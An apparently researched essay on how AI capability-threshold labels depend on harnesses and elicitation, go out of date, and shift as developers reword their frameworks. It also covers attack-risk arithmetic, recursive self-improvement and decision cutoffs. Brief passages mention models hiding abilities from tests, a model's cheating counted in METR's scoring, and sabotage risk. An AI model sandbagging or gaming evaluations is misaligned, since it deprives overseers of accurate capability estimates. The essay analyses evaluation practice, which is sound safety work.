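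The most sensible reading is that a model's weights have reached a threshold if they can do what the threshold describes in at least one harness that the relevant people could realistically build or obtain, so a failure in one harness doesn't cancel a success in another. If ARC-AGI-3 were a test of danger with a cut score of 80%, Astra would get the label despite scoring 62.7% in one harness.

A label based on a measure that needs no harness would depend more closely on the model's weights. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is calculated from the loss and measures how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step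 reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity would also have stayed the same when changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's result.

### Testing a model at its strongest

Developers can avoid many of these problems by testing each model under the strongest elicitation they can manage, such as using a version that rarely refuses, fine-tuning it for the task, giving it good tools and trying several harnesses. This works well for showing that a model has reached a threshold. Once Astra had broken out of a current browser's protections, it didn't matter how many weaker setups would have failed.

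Even the strongest test can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. It gives only a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may find a better setup. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled even OpenAI until its staff examined the harness. A developer that tests its own model would probably avoid that mistake, but it can't show that no better harness exists. Fine-tuning may recover an ability that a model is hiding, but a score that stays low afterward doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

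Developers also have to decide how much effort to put into testing. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, with a margin for techniques that people discover after release. The same weights may therefore need a different label if the expected adversary is a team that can retrain the model rather than a novice with a public jailbreak. The Forum also describes a risk that testing one model at a time can miss, in which an attacker combines a model that is good at generating ideas with another that is good at carrying them out.

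Stronger elicitation doesn't resolve disputes over scoring either. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same attempts, and METR would still have had to decide how to count the cheating if it had used a better harness.

Labels are also harder to compare because each developer will use the harness that suits its own models best. ARC Prize addresses this by reporting results from two harnesses, a shared one for comparing models and another for showing what each model can do at its best. AI developers could do the same for their threshold tests, using the stronger result to choose safeguards and the shared harness to compare models.

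## How does a label go out of date?

A first-aid certificate usually expires after two or three years, because people lose skills they don't practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles about people who had stopped using a skill after training. Within a day of training, their performance had fallen by about 0.1 standard deviations. After more than a year it had fallen by about 1.4, enough to put the average person below roughly 92% of a freshly trained group. People lost more skill at mental tasks than at physical ones.

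A label can go out of date even though a model's weights don't change after training, because the label also depends on things that do change: how well people can use the model, the test and its norms, the wording of the threshold, and the world in which the model might do harm. If a developer updates the weights but keeps the product name, the result is a different model and needs its own assessment.

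### Getting more out of the same weights

*Post-training enhancements* are methods that improve what a finished model can do, such as better prompts, tools, harnesses or some cheap extra training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured each method by how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. A prompting method that helps as much as training with ten times the computing power has a tenfold gain. Most of the methods they surveyed had gains of more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

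Those figures are out of date because developers have since built many of the methods into their products. A model tested today already includes gains that a model from 2022 picked up after its release. The estimates also can't simply be multiplied together, since two methods may fix the same weakness.

Later models have still performed better when run differently. GPT-5.6 Sol improved on ARC-AGI-3 after two settings were changed, and GPT-5.5 improved on a long hacking task when given a higher token limit.

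The problem is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, because the developer can't take them back if someone later finds a way to make them dangerous. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous retraining could make them. They trained gpt-oss on biological threat tasks with web browsing, and separately on hacking challenges (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Both versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below "High" in both areas.

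This is a much better basis for a lasting label than a test of the model as released, because it covers many of the improvements that outsiders could make. But it used the methods and data available to one company in 2025, and it relies on the earlier judgment that o3 was below "High".

A test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, so better methods can overturn a finding that a model is *below* a threshold, but not a demonstration that it is above one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) tried to allow for better methods. To show that a model was below a threshold, the company had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach it unless widely accessible enhancements improved surprisingly fast. The company also left some safety margin in case someone modified or stole the model in the months after testing, but conceded that the effects of either were very difficult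 to estimate.

### When to test again

Early frameworks dealt with this by setting intervals for new tests. They often measured these intervals in *effective compute*, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. A fourfold increase in effective compute means the model improved as much as the baseline model would have with four times the computing power in training.

| Framework | When the developer tests or reviews again |
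|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months |
| OpenAI, 2023 draft | After a twofold increase in effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Aim of every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated enhancements |
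| OpenAI, 2025 | Before new frontier deployments, and after significant changes to an existing one, such as allowing fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | A report on the risks of all public models every three to six months |

According to the 2023 estimates, one good enhancement could improve a model more than the fourfold increase in effective compute that triggered new tests at Anthropic. The company had no way to convert enhancements into effective compute, so it triggered a review after six months of them, regardless of how fast progress had been.

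Anthropic found the three-month rule hard to keep. In its first review of its own compliance, it reported finishing one round of tests three days late because its teams were still improving how they drew out the model's abilities. Some of the tests also lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. The company doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval is reasonable if a weak test every three months would miss more than a thorough one every six, but it leaves a wrong label in place for longer.

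In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced the fixed triggers with Risk Reports. Each report covers every model that is public at the time, so older models are reviewed even if the company has released nothing new. The report must present the evaluations behind its conclusions, but the policy doesn't explicitly require the company to rerun them. A report may therefore rely on an old test of an old model, even if people have since found ways to get better performance from that model.

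The information in a review can also be older than its publication date. Since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has let a Risk Report describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, the information in the first could be about seven months old by then. The earlier rule allowed a similar delay, because it gave the company about another month to finish testing after six months of enhancements. The policy requires a separate analysis between reports for a significantly more capable new model, but not for a better harness on an old one.

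### Aging norms

A test can also go out of date. Average IQ scores in the United States rose by about three points a decade over much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the *Flynn effect*. Publishers set the average score at 100 based on the results of a norm group. At that rate of increase, the average person would score about 106 on a test whose norms were 20 years old.

This has a large effect at a cutoff of 70. On fresh norms, 2.3% of people score below it. On norms that have aged by six points, 70 is 36 points below the current average, or 2.4 standard deviations, and only 0.8% score below it. The share of people below the cutoff therefore nearly triples when a new edition replaces the old one, although nobody's ability has changed.

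*The Flynn Effect and U.S. Policies* (Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci, 2003) found this pattern in American schoolchildren's repeated IQ scores, collected from nine sites around the country. Children near or slightly below the cutoff lost an average of 5.6 points when a school retested them on a newly normed edition. They were also more likely to be diagnosed with intellectual disability than similar children retested on the old edition, so whether a child got special education could depend on which edition the school used.

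In death penalty cases, the same few points can decide whether a state may execute someone. Defense lawyers often ask the court to subtract 0.3 points for every year since the test was normed, so a score of 75 on a test normed 20 years ago becomes 69. This adjustment is separate from the margin of error that courts already consider. *The Flynn Effect*, a 2014 meta-analysis by Trahan, Stuebing and colleagues, found a slower average rise of 2.31 points a decade, which would lower the same score only to 70.4.

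Opponents of the correction argue that psychologists don't normally adjust scores this way, and that an average trend can't show how much to adjust one person's score. Federal appeals courts have also disagreed with each other about the effect. The Fourth Circuit told a lower court in 2005 to consider evidence about it, while the Fifth Circuit noted in 2007 that it had not accepted the effect as scientifically valid.

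The case for some correction seems stronger. The diagnosis compares people with their contemporaries, but an old test compares them with people from 20 years earlier. Because the error is in the norms, it affects everyone who takes the test, however much their own ability would have changed. The size of the correction is much less certain, so a rule that subtracts exactly six points gives a false impression of accuracy.

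AI developers who use human experts as a norm group may run into a similar problem. If experts now use AI tools in their everyday work, a new panel with those tools could score well above an older panel without them, and a model that beat the older panel might lose to the new one. Testing against a criterion, such as whether the model can break into a given system, avoids this problem.

### Corrected tests

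Evaluators also find mistakes in their tests. In March 2026, METR corrected its time-horizon estimates in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% correction would lower a model measured at 12 hours to 9.6 hours, putting it below a 10-hour threshold.

In June, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard math problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. If a model had solved 20 of the original 50 and none of the dropped problems, its score would rise from 40% to 47% even though it had solved no additional problems.

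These corrections differ from the Flynn effect, in which an IQ test that was accurate when new can become less accurate as the population changes. An error in a scoring method or an answer key is there from the start, so labels based on it were never right, even if nobody could have known that at the time.

Developers can correct old AI results more easily than schools can correct old diagnoses. A school can't retest a child as they were in 1992, but a developer that has kept an old model's weights can run that model on the corrected test. If the developer corrects only the new model's score, part of the difference between the two models' scores will come from the correction.

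### A moving definition

Developers also rewrite the thresholds. Anthropic, for example, added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025 and later merged them back into one. The next table traces the wording from May 2025, when the two levels were called AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5.

| Version | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | AI R&D-4: a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. AI R&D-5: a model can dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
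| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress is, or will be, twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice the fastest extended pace that the company has seen without significant help from AI |

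On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, AI R&D-4, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company wanted. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold. The new version still addressed the concern behind it, although the timing looks convenient. AI R&D-4 had required a written argument that the model wouldn't cause harm by pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 added a separate category for AI systems with the opportunity to commit sabotage, and the company must cover the risks from these systems in its reports.

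An easy way to rule out the threshold also seems to have stopped working for the leading models. In May 2025, it was enough to show that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By June 2026, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, although that model came from another company.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled an ambiguity in the February wording, which readers could have taken to mean doubling researchers' productivity. The new text refers to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, and a footnote explains that doubling the inputs to research need not double that pace. On its website, Anthropic described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the policy's own changelog mentions "some substantive changes".

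The July revision can change the label even when the facts stay the same. Suppose the company's models gained at most 14 points a year on some index before AI contributed much to the research. The company now expects that they would gain only 7 points this year without AI tools, but with the tools they gain 14. Under the April wording, this meets the doubling condition because 14 is twice the expected 7. Under the July wording, the gain would also have to be twice the earlier 14 points, or 28, so it falls short.

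Anthropic made the change with this kind of case in mind. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, where AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the overall trend may continue unchanged. That is a sensible reason, and the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But a reader who sees only "threshold not met" in both May and August can't tell that the threshold was harder to meet in August.

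The definition also changed from what a model could do, in February, to what the company observes: since April, the company can meet the threshold if it observes *or expects* a doubled pace. Without that change, the November 2026 finding that the company had met the threshold but its newest model had not would have made little sense. According to Zinner, the company had warned in an earlier amendment to its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

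A few days before the split verdict, METR published an outside analysis based on Anthropic's internal data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The policy's threshold is similar, but it compares the current pace with progress *without* significant help from AI, and the company's researchers may already have had some a year earlier. Anthropic also redacted much of the analysis, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

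Definitions have changed in other areas too. The upper weapons threshold used to refer to state programs and now refers to scarce specialists. In between, from February to May 2026, it required significant help for groups such as expert-backed teams, with weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough. The February rewrite also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from both weapons thresholds, so a model that gave novices significant help only with those could have met the old CBRN-3 but wouldn't meet its successor.

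Anthropic had set no threshold for cyberattacks by version 2.2, but they were the only capability it listed there for ongoing assessment. It planned to test for them, consult experts and work out in a later version where the threshold should be and which safeguards it would require. None of versions 3.0 to 3.4 added a threshold.

OpenAI may be next, though it does not appear to have published the rewritten framework that Constantin reported on in August. It rated Astra "Critical" on September 1 under the existing framework. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* covers an October update to the Model Spec, a separate document about how models should behave. Once the new framework appears, a new "Critical" rating may not mean the same thing as an older one.

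Developers can limit the confusion by publishing the framework version with each label. When they change a threshold, they can also judge the last few models by both the old and new wording. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has separate sections on the updated thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons, which at least makes the changes easy to find.

### Leaks, patches and new baselines

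Some labels go out of date because of changes outside the model and its test. For example, if test questions leak, the next model's training data may include the answers, which can raise its score and make ordinary progress look like a jump. A leak can't raise the score of a model that has already finished training, unless that model can search the web during the test.

OpenAI's test of 20 software flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff shows how quickly a label can go out of date. A model trained on text from the end of 2026 could have read about all of them. Its developer would need a new set of flaws, which may be easier or harder. Exam boards repeat a few old questions in each new exam so that scores on the two can be compared, but repeated questions are the most likely to leak. AI developers can do better by running the old model on the new set as well, as OpenAI did when it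 gave the same flaws to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Once a browser's maker fixes the flaws that Astra exploited, those attacks stop working on updated browsers. The model can still look for new flaws, so a patch alone is a poor reason to remove the label. The label could lapse if defenders used similar models to find and fix flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. OpenAI's "Critical" level refers to "hardened" systems, and a system that counts as hardened today may look poorly protected in two years. An unchanged model might then no longer fit the description. In 2025, Anthropic said that stronger safeguards might turn out to be unnecessary, partly because such skills could be used for defense.

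Thresholds based on uplift depend on what people could do without the model. Suppose novices score 25% on a planning task with the tools of 2023, 45% with today's freely available models, and 60% with a new model. Their score with the new model is 2.4 times the 2023 score but about 1.3 times today's. If the label requires at least a doubling, the new model qualifies under the 2023 baseline but not under the current one.

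A fixed baseline year, such as 2023 for Anthropic or 2021 for OpenAI, keeps the threshold constant, but the baseline gets harder to measure every year. A control group without a chatbot still uses a web full of AI-written explanations, and many of its volunteers will have learned some of their science from a model. If that raises the control group's score, a new trial will underestimate uplift over the 2023 baseline.

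A current baseline instead measures how much one more release adds to the danger. Anthropic allows itself to consider this added danger when deciding whether to go ahead with a model, but promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if other companies' models pose much the same risk. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. The label can therefore stay the same while the case for releasing the model changes as competitors release theirs.

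## Can a smooth rise in capability cause a sudden rise in danger?

Even if a newly labeled model's capability is on trend, its label could mark a sudden rise in danger, depending on how capability leads to harm.

### Attempts, success and damage

Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from each kind of attack by multiplying three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

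To find the harm that AI adds, they subtract the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with it, then add up the differences over all kinds of attack. Suppose criminals try a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected harm is $2 million a year. If a model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $6 million a year, so the model adds $4 million.

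Harm can grow faster than any one of the factors because they multiply. A model that doubled all three would make the harm eight times as large. But the harm still rises smoothly if each factor does.

The estimate also has a multiplier for access. It is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface, lower if the developer vets users, and possibly higher for open weights. Danger can therefore jump on the day a model is released, even though its capability has not changed.

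Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. Their baseline without AI is about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, restrictions on access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Many of the inputs are the researchers' own provisional guesses, and the estimate leaves out any help that AI gives defenders.

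Anterola and colleagues estimate that about 73% of the added harm comes from common attacks such as phishing and ready-made malware, which don't require a model to complete a long network intrusion. Even if that ability appeared suddenly, most of the estimated harm would not appear with it. They caution that the 73% reflects how they built their estimate and isn't an independent finding. Their calculation also covers only one level of capability, so it can't show whether harm rises faster near a threshold than elsewhere.

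### The stage that holds everything up

Many attacks succeed only if every stage succeeds, so the chances multiply, as in the multi-step tasks discussed earlier. A novice with a 90% chance of getting a weapon's design right, a 90% chance of obtaining the materials and a 10% chance of completing the laboratory work would have about an 8% chance of making the weapon.

| What a model improves | Design | Materials | Laboratory work | Whole project |
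|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% | 10% | 8.1% |
| Design and materials | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Laboratory work | 90% | 90% | 50% | 40.5% |

Perfecting the design and the materials raises the project's chance of success from about 8% to 10%. Raising the laboratory work's success rate from 10% to 50% instead brings the project's chance to about 41%. The project's chance rises by the same factor as the stage's, so improving a stage that starts at 10% can raise it up to tenfold, while improving one that starts at 90% can raise it by a factor of only 1.1.

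A model can get top marks on a test of biological knowledge without changing the risk much, if novices could already find most of that knowledge elsewhere. A later model with the same marks would double the risk if it raised novices' chance of success at the laboratory stage from 10% to 20%.

Danger may then stay nearly flat for years before it climbs, but it climbs only as suddenly as the limiting stage improves. If each new generation of models adds five percentage points to the chance of success at the laboratory stage, the whole project's chance of success rises by about four points per generation, without a jump.

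Some stages have substitutes, so an attacker who fails one way can try another. For example, an intruder may get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. The stage fails only if both routes fail:

chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − chance by trickery) × (1 − chance by software flaw)

If trickery works 30% of the time and exploiting software flaws works 20% of the time, and the two fail independently, an intruder who tries both gets in 44% of the time. A model that helps only with software flaws, and raises that route's success rate to 80%, raises the whole stage's to 86%. An evaluator who treats such a stage as a single obstacle will underestimate the danger. Anterola and colleagues think that obtaining and delivering a biological weapon may both have substitutes, but they call this judgment contested.

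Attackers also differ in what they lack. A small improvement in a model may suddenly make an attack possible for one team, but if other teams lack different things, each improvement enables only a few more attacks. Harm to society rises sharply only if many attackers lack the same thing. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold implies that many of them lack specialists. If that is right, a model that could replace specialists would help every team that already had everything else it needed. The idea is plausible, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check it against past cases.

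There is more data on cyberattacks. On AISI's 32-step cyber range, Anterola and colleagues list an average of 16 completed steps for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6 never finished the attack in ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it twice (three times in AISI's count). If only a complete takeover did damage, those six extra steps would have made a harmless model harmful. In practice, an intruder who gets halfway may already be able to steal files, whereas a half-finished weapon is much less use to an attacker. Harm from cyberattacks therefore probably rises more gradually than the number of completed attacks.

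### Novices in a real laboratory

If laboratory work is what stops novices, the most useful evidence comes from watching them attempt it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the ordinary internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time, without safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modeled a virology project.

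The main outcome was finishing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample.

In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models may therefore have slightly lowered the success rate, left it unchanged or more than doubled it. The trial had little statistical power because so few people finished the tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

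The partial results are consistent with a bottleneck. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on 21 of them but didn't finish more projects. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn some manual skills better by watching. Models that beat experts on written biology tests therefore made much less difference in the lab.

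Participants in the trial could use Claude Opus 4 throughout and GPT-5 in the last two weeks, and both models had precautionary labels in biology. Hong and colleagues found no sign that such models turned novices into competent virologists, but their interval is too wide to rule out help that a developer would call significant. Both models are more than a year old, and a trial with current ones could turn out differently.

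One trial can't show whether uplift rises smoothly or suddenly, because that takes similar trials with several generations of models. The closest thing is a series of Anthropic trials of how much its models helped experts write protocols. According to Anterola and colleagues, experts scored 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anterola and colleagues found no confidence intervals, so these differences may be chance.

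Better equipment could remove the laboratory bottleneck faster than better chatbots could. Anterola and colleagues cite systems that connect AI agents to smart glasses and robots to help with laboratory work in real time. If machines take over the manual tasks that novices lack the skill to do, better software will start to improve novices' results in the laboratory, the stage that now limits them.

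### When progress speeds up progress

AI research may have a threshold in the strict sense, a value at which the whole process starts to behave differently. Suppose each unit of progress makes AI better at AI research, which yields *r* more units. Those yield *r* × *r* more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

| *r* | Total progress from one unit |
|---|---|
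| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A steady rise in *r* has small effects at first and enormous ones as *r* nears 1. The effect of a single push eventually dies out if *r* is below 1, but never does if *r* is 1 or higher. This cutoff follows from the arithmetic, so nobody has to choose it.

Even so, little changes on the day *r* passes 1, because each round of improvement takes time. After ten rounds, one unit grows to a total of 9.6 units if *r* is 0.99 and 10.5 if it is 1.01. After 100 rounds, the totals are 63 and 170. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models both this delay and the growing difficulty of further improvements.

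Developers' thresholds for AI research come earlier than this. If people keep adding progress at a steady rate, feedback multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *r*). If feedback were the only cause of the acceleration, the pace would reach Anthropic's threshold of a doubling at an *r* of 0.5 and OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold increase at 0.8. A company could therefore reach either threshold while its progress still depended on human effort.

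*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close the feedback is to 1. It examines whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and computing power stopped growing. Unlike in the simple sum, feedback below 1 in this model slows progress but does not stop it.

The calculation starts from estimates that AI methods become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort also roughly triples. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's ECI score. To keep up the pace without more people or chips, those 7 points alone would have to triple research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

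The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI coding tools had no clearly proven benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which implies a feedback of a little under 0.6.

This rough estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely exaggerated, and they cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would put the feedback at only about 0.3. But the estimate is an average over 16 points, so it could miss a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 17% per point, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the rate is rising and don't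 rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Some company data point to a rise in AI use and capability. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes current agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It gives no year for the next stage, in which agents could build and train models themselves.

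Skeptics expect bottlenecks here too. New ideas need experiments, which need chips, and some better methods may help only in larger training runs. AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training has two equally expensive parts and AI makes one free, the total cost falls by only half. The feedback could therefore exceed 1 for a while and then stall. Progress might also be concentrated in programming and math, and give little help to a novice in a laboratory.

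Forecasters also disagree. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark and the survey were forecasting different events, so both forecasts could be reasonable.

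Even a fast transition might take years. A commenter on *the ai explosion might never happen* summarizes an older model by Tom Davidson that estimates the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The median estimate was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. That would be very fast for a government, but developers could release and label many models in that time.

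### Impairment that rises without a step

For some conditions, harm rises steadily with severity. A diagnosis of ADHD requires impairment in daily life as well as a certain level of symptoms. If impairment rose sharply at some level of symptoms, that level would be a natural cutoff.

Arildskov and colleagues looked for such a step in *How much impairment is required for ADHD?* (2021). They asked the parents of about 2,000 children in the first three grades of school to rate their child's symptoms and impairment. The children came from the general population, which avoids the gap that recruiting from clinics can create. They fitted curves to the ratings, and also lines that could change slope at some point. Impairment rose in a straight line with symptoms, with no step or change of slope at high symptom scores. The result held when they adjusted for sex, social background, and conduct and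 emotional problems.

Data on 27,440 twins in *Changes in parental attitudes toward attention‐deficit/hyperactivity disorder impairment over time* suggest that the line may bend:

| ADHD symptom score | Average impairment score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 to 4 | 0.08 |
| 4.5 to 8 | 0.61 |
| 8.5 to 12 | 1.51 |
| 12.5 or more | 2.60 |

Impairment rises slowly at first and faster above a symptom score of about 4, but these averages show no sudden step. The questionnaire may explain part of the faster rise. All 10,277 children without symptoms had an impairment score of zero, which suggests that the questionnaire counted impairment only in children with symptoms.

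Impairment may rise smoothly because each symptom causes some trouble by itself. A child who keeps losing homework has a problem whether or not they also interrupt the teacher. Similarly, a model that writes slightly better phishing emails will fool a few more people. A threshold label for phishing would therefore be less likely to mark a sudden jump in harm than one for novel weapons, where a single missing skill can stop the project.

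Psychiatrists have set diagnostic cutoffs even where impairment rises steadily with symptoms. For the fourth edition of the DSM, researchers chose thresholds for disruptive behavior disorders using plots of symptoms against impairment. According to *Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced*, those plots were almost always linear. For ADHD, *Breaking down the attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder construct to build a valid diagnosis* cites research in which impairment did not differ significantly between cutoffs of five and six symptoms. This would be expected if each extra symptom adds only a little impairment.

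## Where should a line be drawn if there is no natural one?

Some cutoffs are better than others even where harm rises steadily, as impairment does with ADHD symptoms, because acting too early may be a far worse mistake than acting too late, or the reverse.

### Weighing the two mistakes

A developer that isn't sure whether its model has crossed a capability threshold can add safeguards or leave them out. Either choice may turn out to be wrong:

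| | Model is below the threshold | Model is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | C1 | 0 |
| Leave them out | 0 | C2 |

C1 is the cost of needless safeguards, such as a delayed release or biologists who can't get answers to harmless questions. C2 is the cost of missing a crossing, which is the harm that safeguards would have prevented minus what they would have cost. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and leaving them out has an expected cost of p × C2. Adding them is better when:

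p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1, or p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If missing a threshold crossing is 19 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the developer should add safeguards once the probability of a crossing reaches 1/20, or 5%. If it is 999 times as bad, the developer should add them at 0.1%.

Doctors have the same rule for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria and lung cancer as examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

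The cutoff also depends on how well the safeguards work. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit and a missed crossing would do 20 units of harm. If the safeguards would prevent all of that harm, C2 is 19 and the cutoff is 5%. If they would prevent only half, C2 is 9 and the cutoff is 10%.

With a cutoff this low, a developer can defend acting because it "cannot rule out" that a model is above the threshold. In the earlier hypothetical test, a pass raised the chance that the model was above the threshold from 10% to about 17%, and a failure lowered it to about 1%. A developer with a 5% cutoff should therefore add safeguards unless the model fails the test, even if the developer thinks the model is probably below the threshold.

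A label given under this rule is weak evidence that a model has the capability, since the rule applies at any probability from 5% to 100%. If a developer labeled 20 models that each had a 10% chance of being above the threshold, about 18 of the labels would be false alarms, even with the rule working as intended.

The more harm a missed capability could cause, the stronger the evidence a developer needs before leaving safeguards out. Lowering the probability that safeguards are needed from 10% to 5% means cutting the odds roughly in half, but lowering it from 10% to 0.1% means dividing the odds by 111. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts such evidence takes. If a model responds harmfully to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, 138 prompts without a harmful response halve the odds of the higher rate. If the two possible rates are 1 in 100,000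 and half that, halving the odds takes about 139,000 prompts.

Skilled attackers can provide this evidence much faster. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, so a single failed attempt divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Three independent failures would lower a 10% probability of danger to below 0.1%. A developer with only question sets may never rule out a rare danger.

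By this formula, misjudging a borderline model is a small mistake if the developer has estimated C1 and C2 reasonably well, so disputes over such models matter little. Both choices have the same expected loss at the cutoff, and the difference between them stays small nearby. If C1 is 1 and C2 is 19, adding safeguards at a probability of 4% has an expected loss only 0.2 units higher than leaving them out, while leaving them out at 50% is worse by 9 units.

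### How doctors moved a line

Doctors write blood pressure as two numbers, the pressure when the heart beats (systolic) over the pressure between beats (diastolic). The risk of stroke and heart disease rises continuously from a systolic pressure of 115 or lower, so *Status report on hypertension in Africa* calls any cutoff above that arbitrary. The choice of cutoff still matters, because by the report's estimate about 4% of African adults over 30 would qualify for treatment at 160/95, compared with nearly 22% at 140/90.

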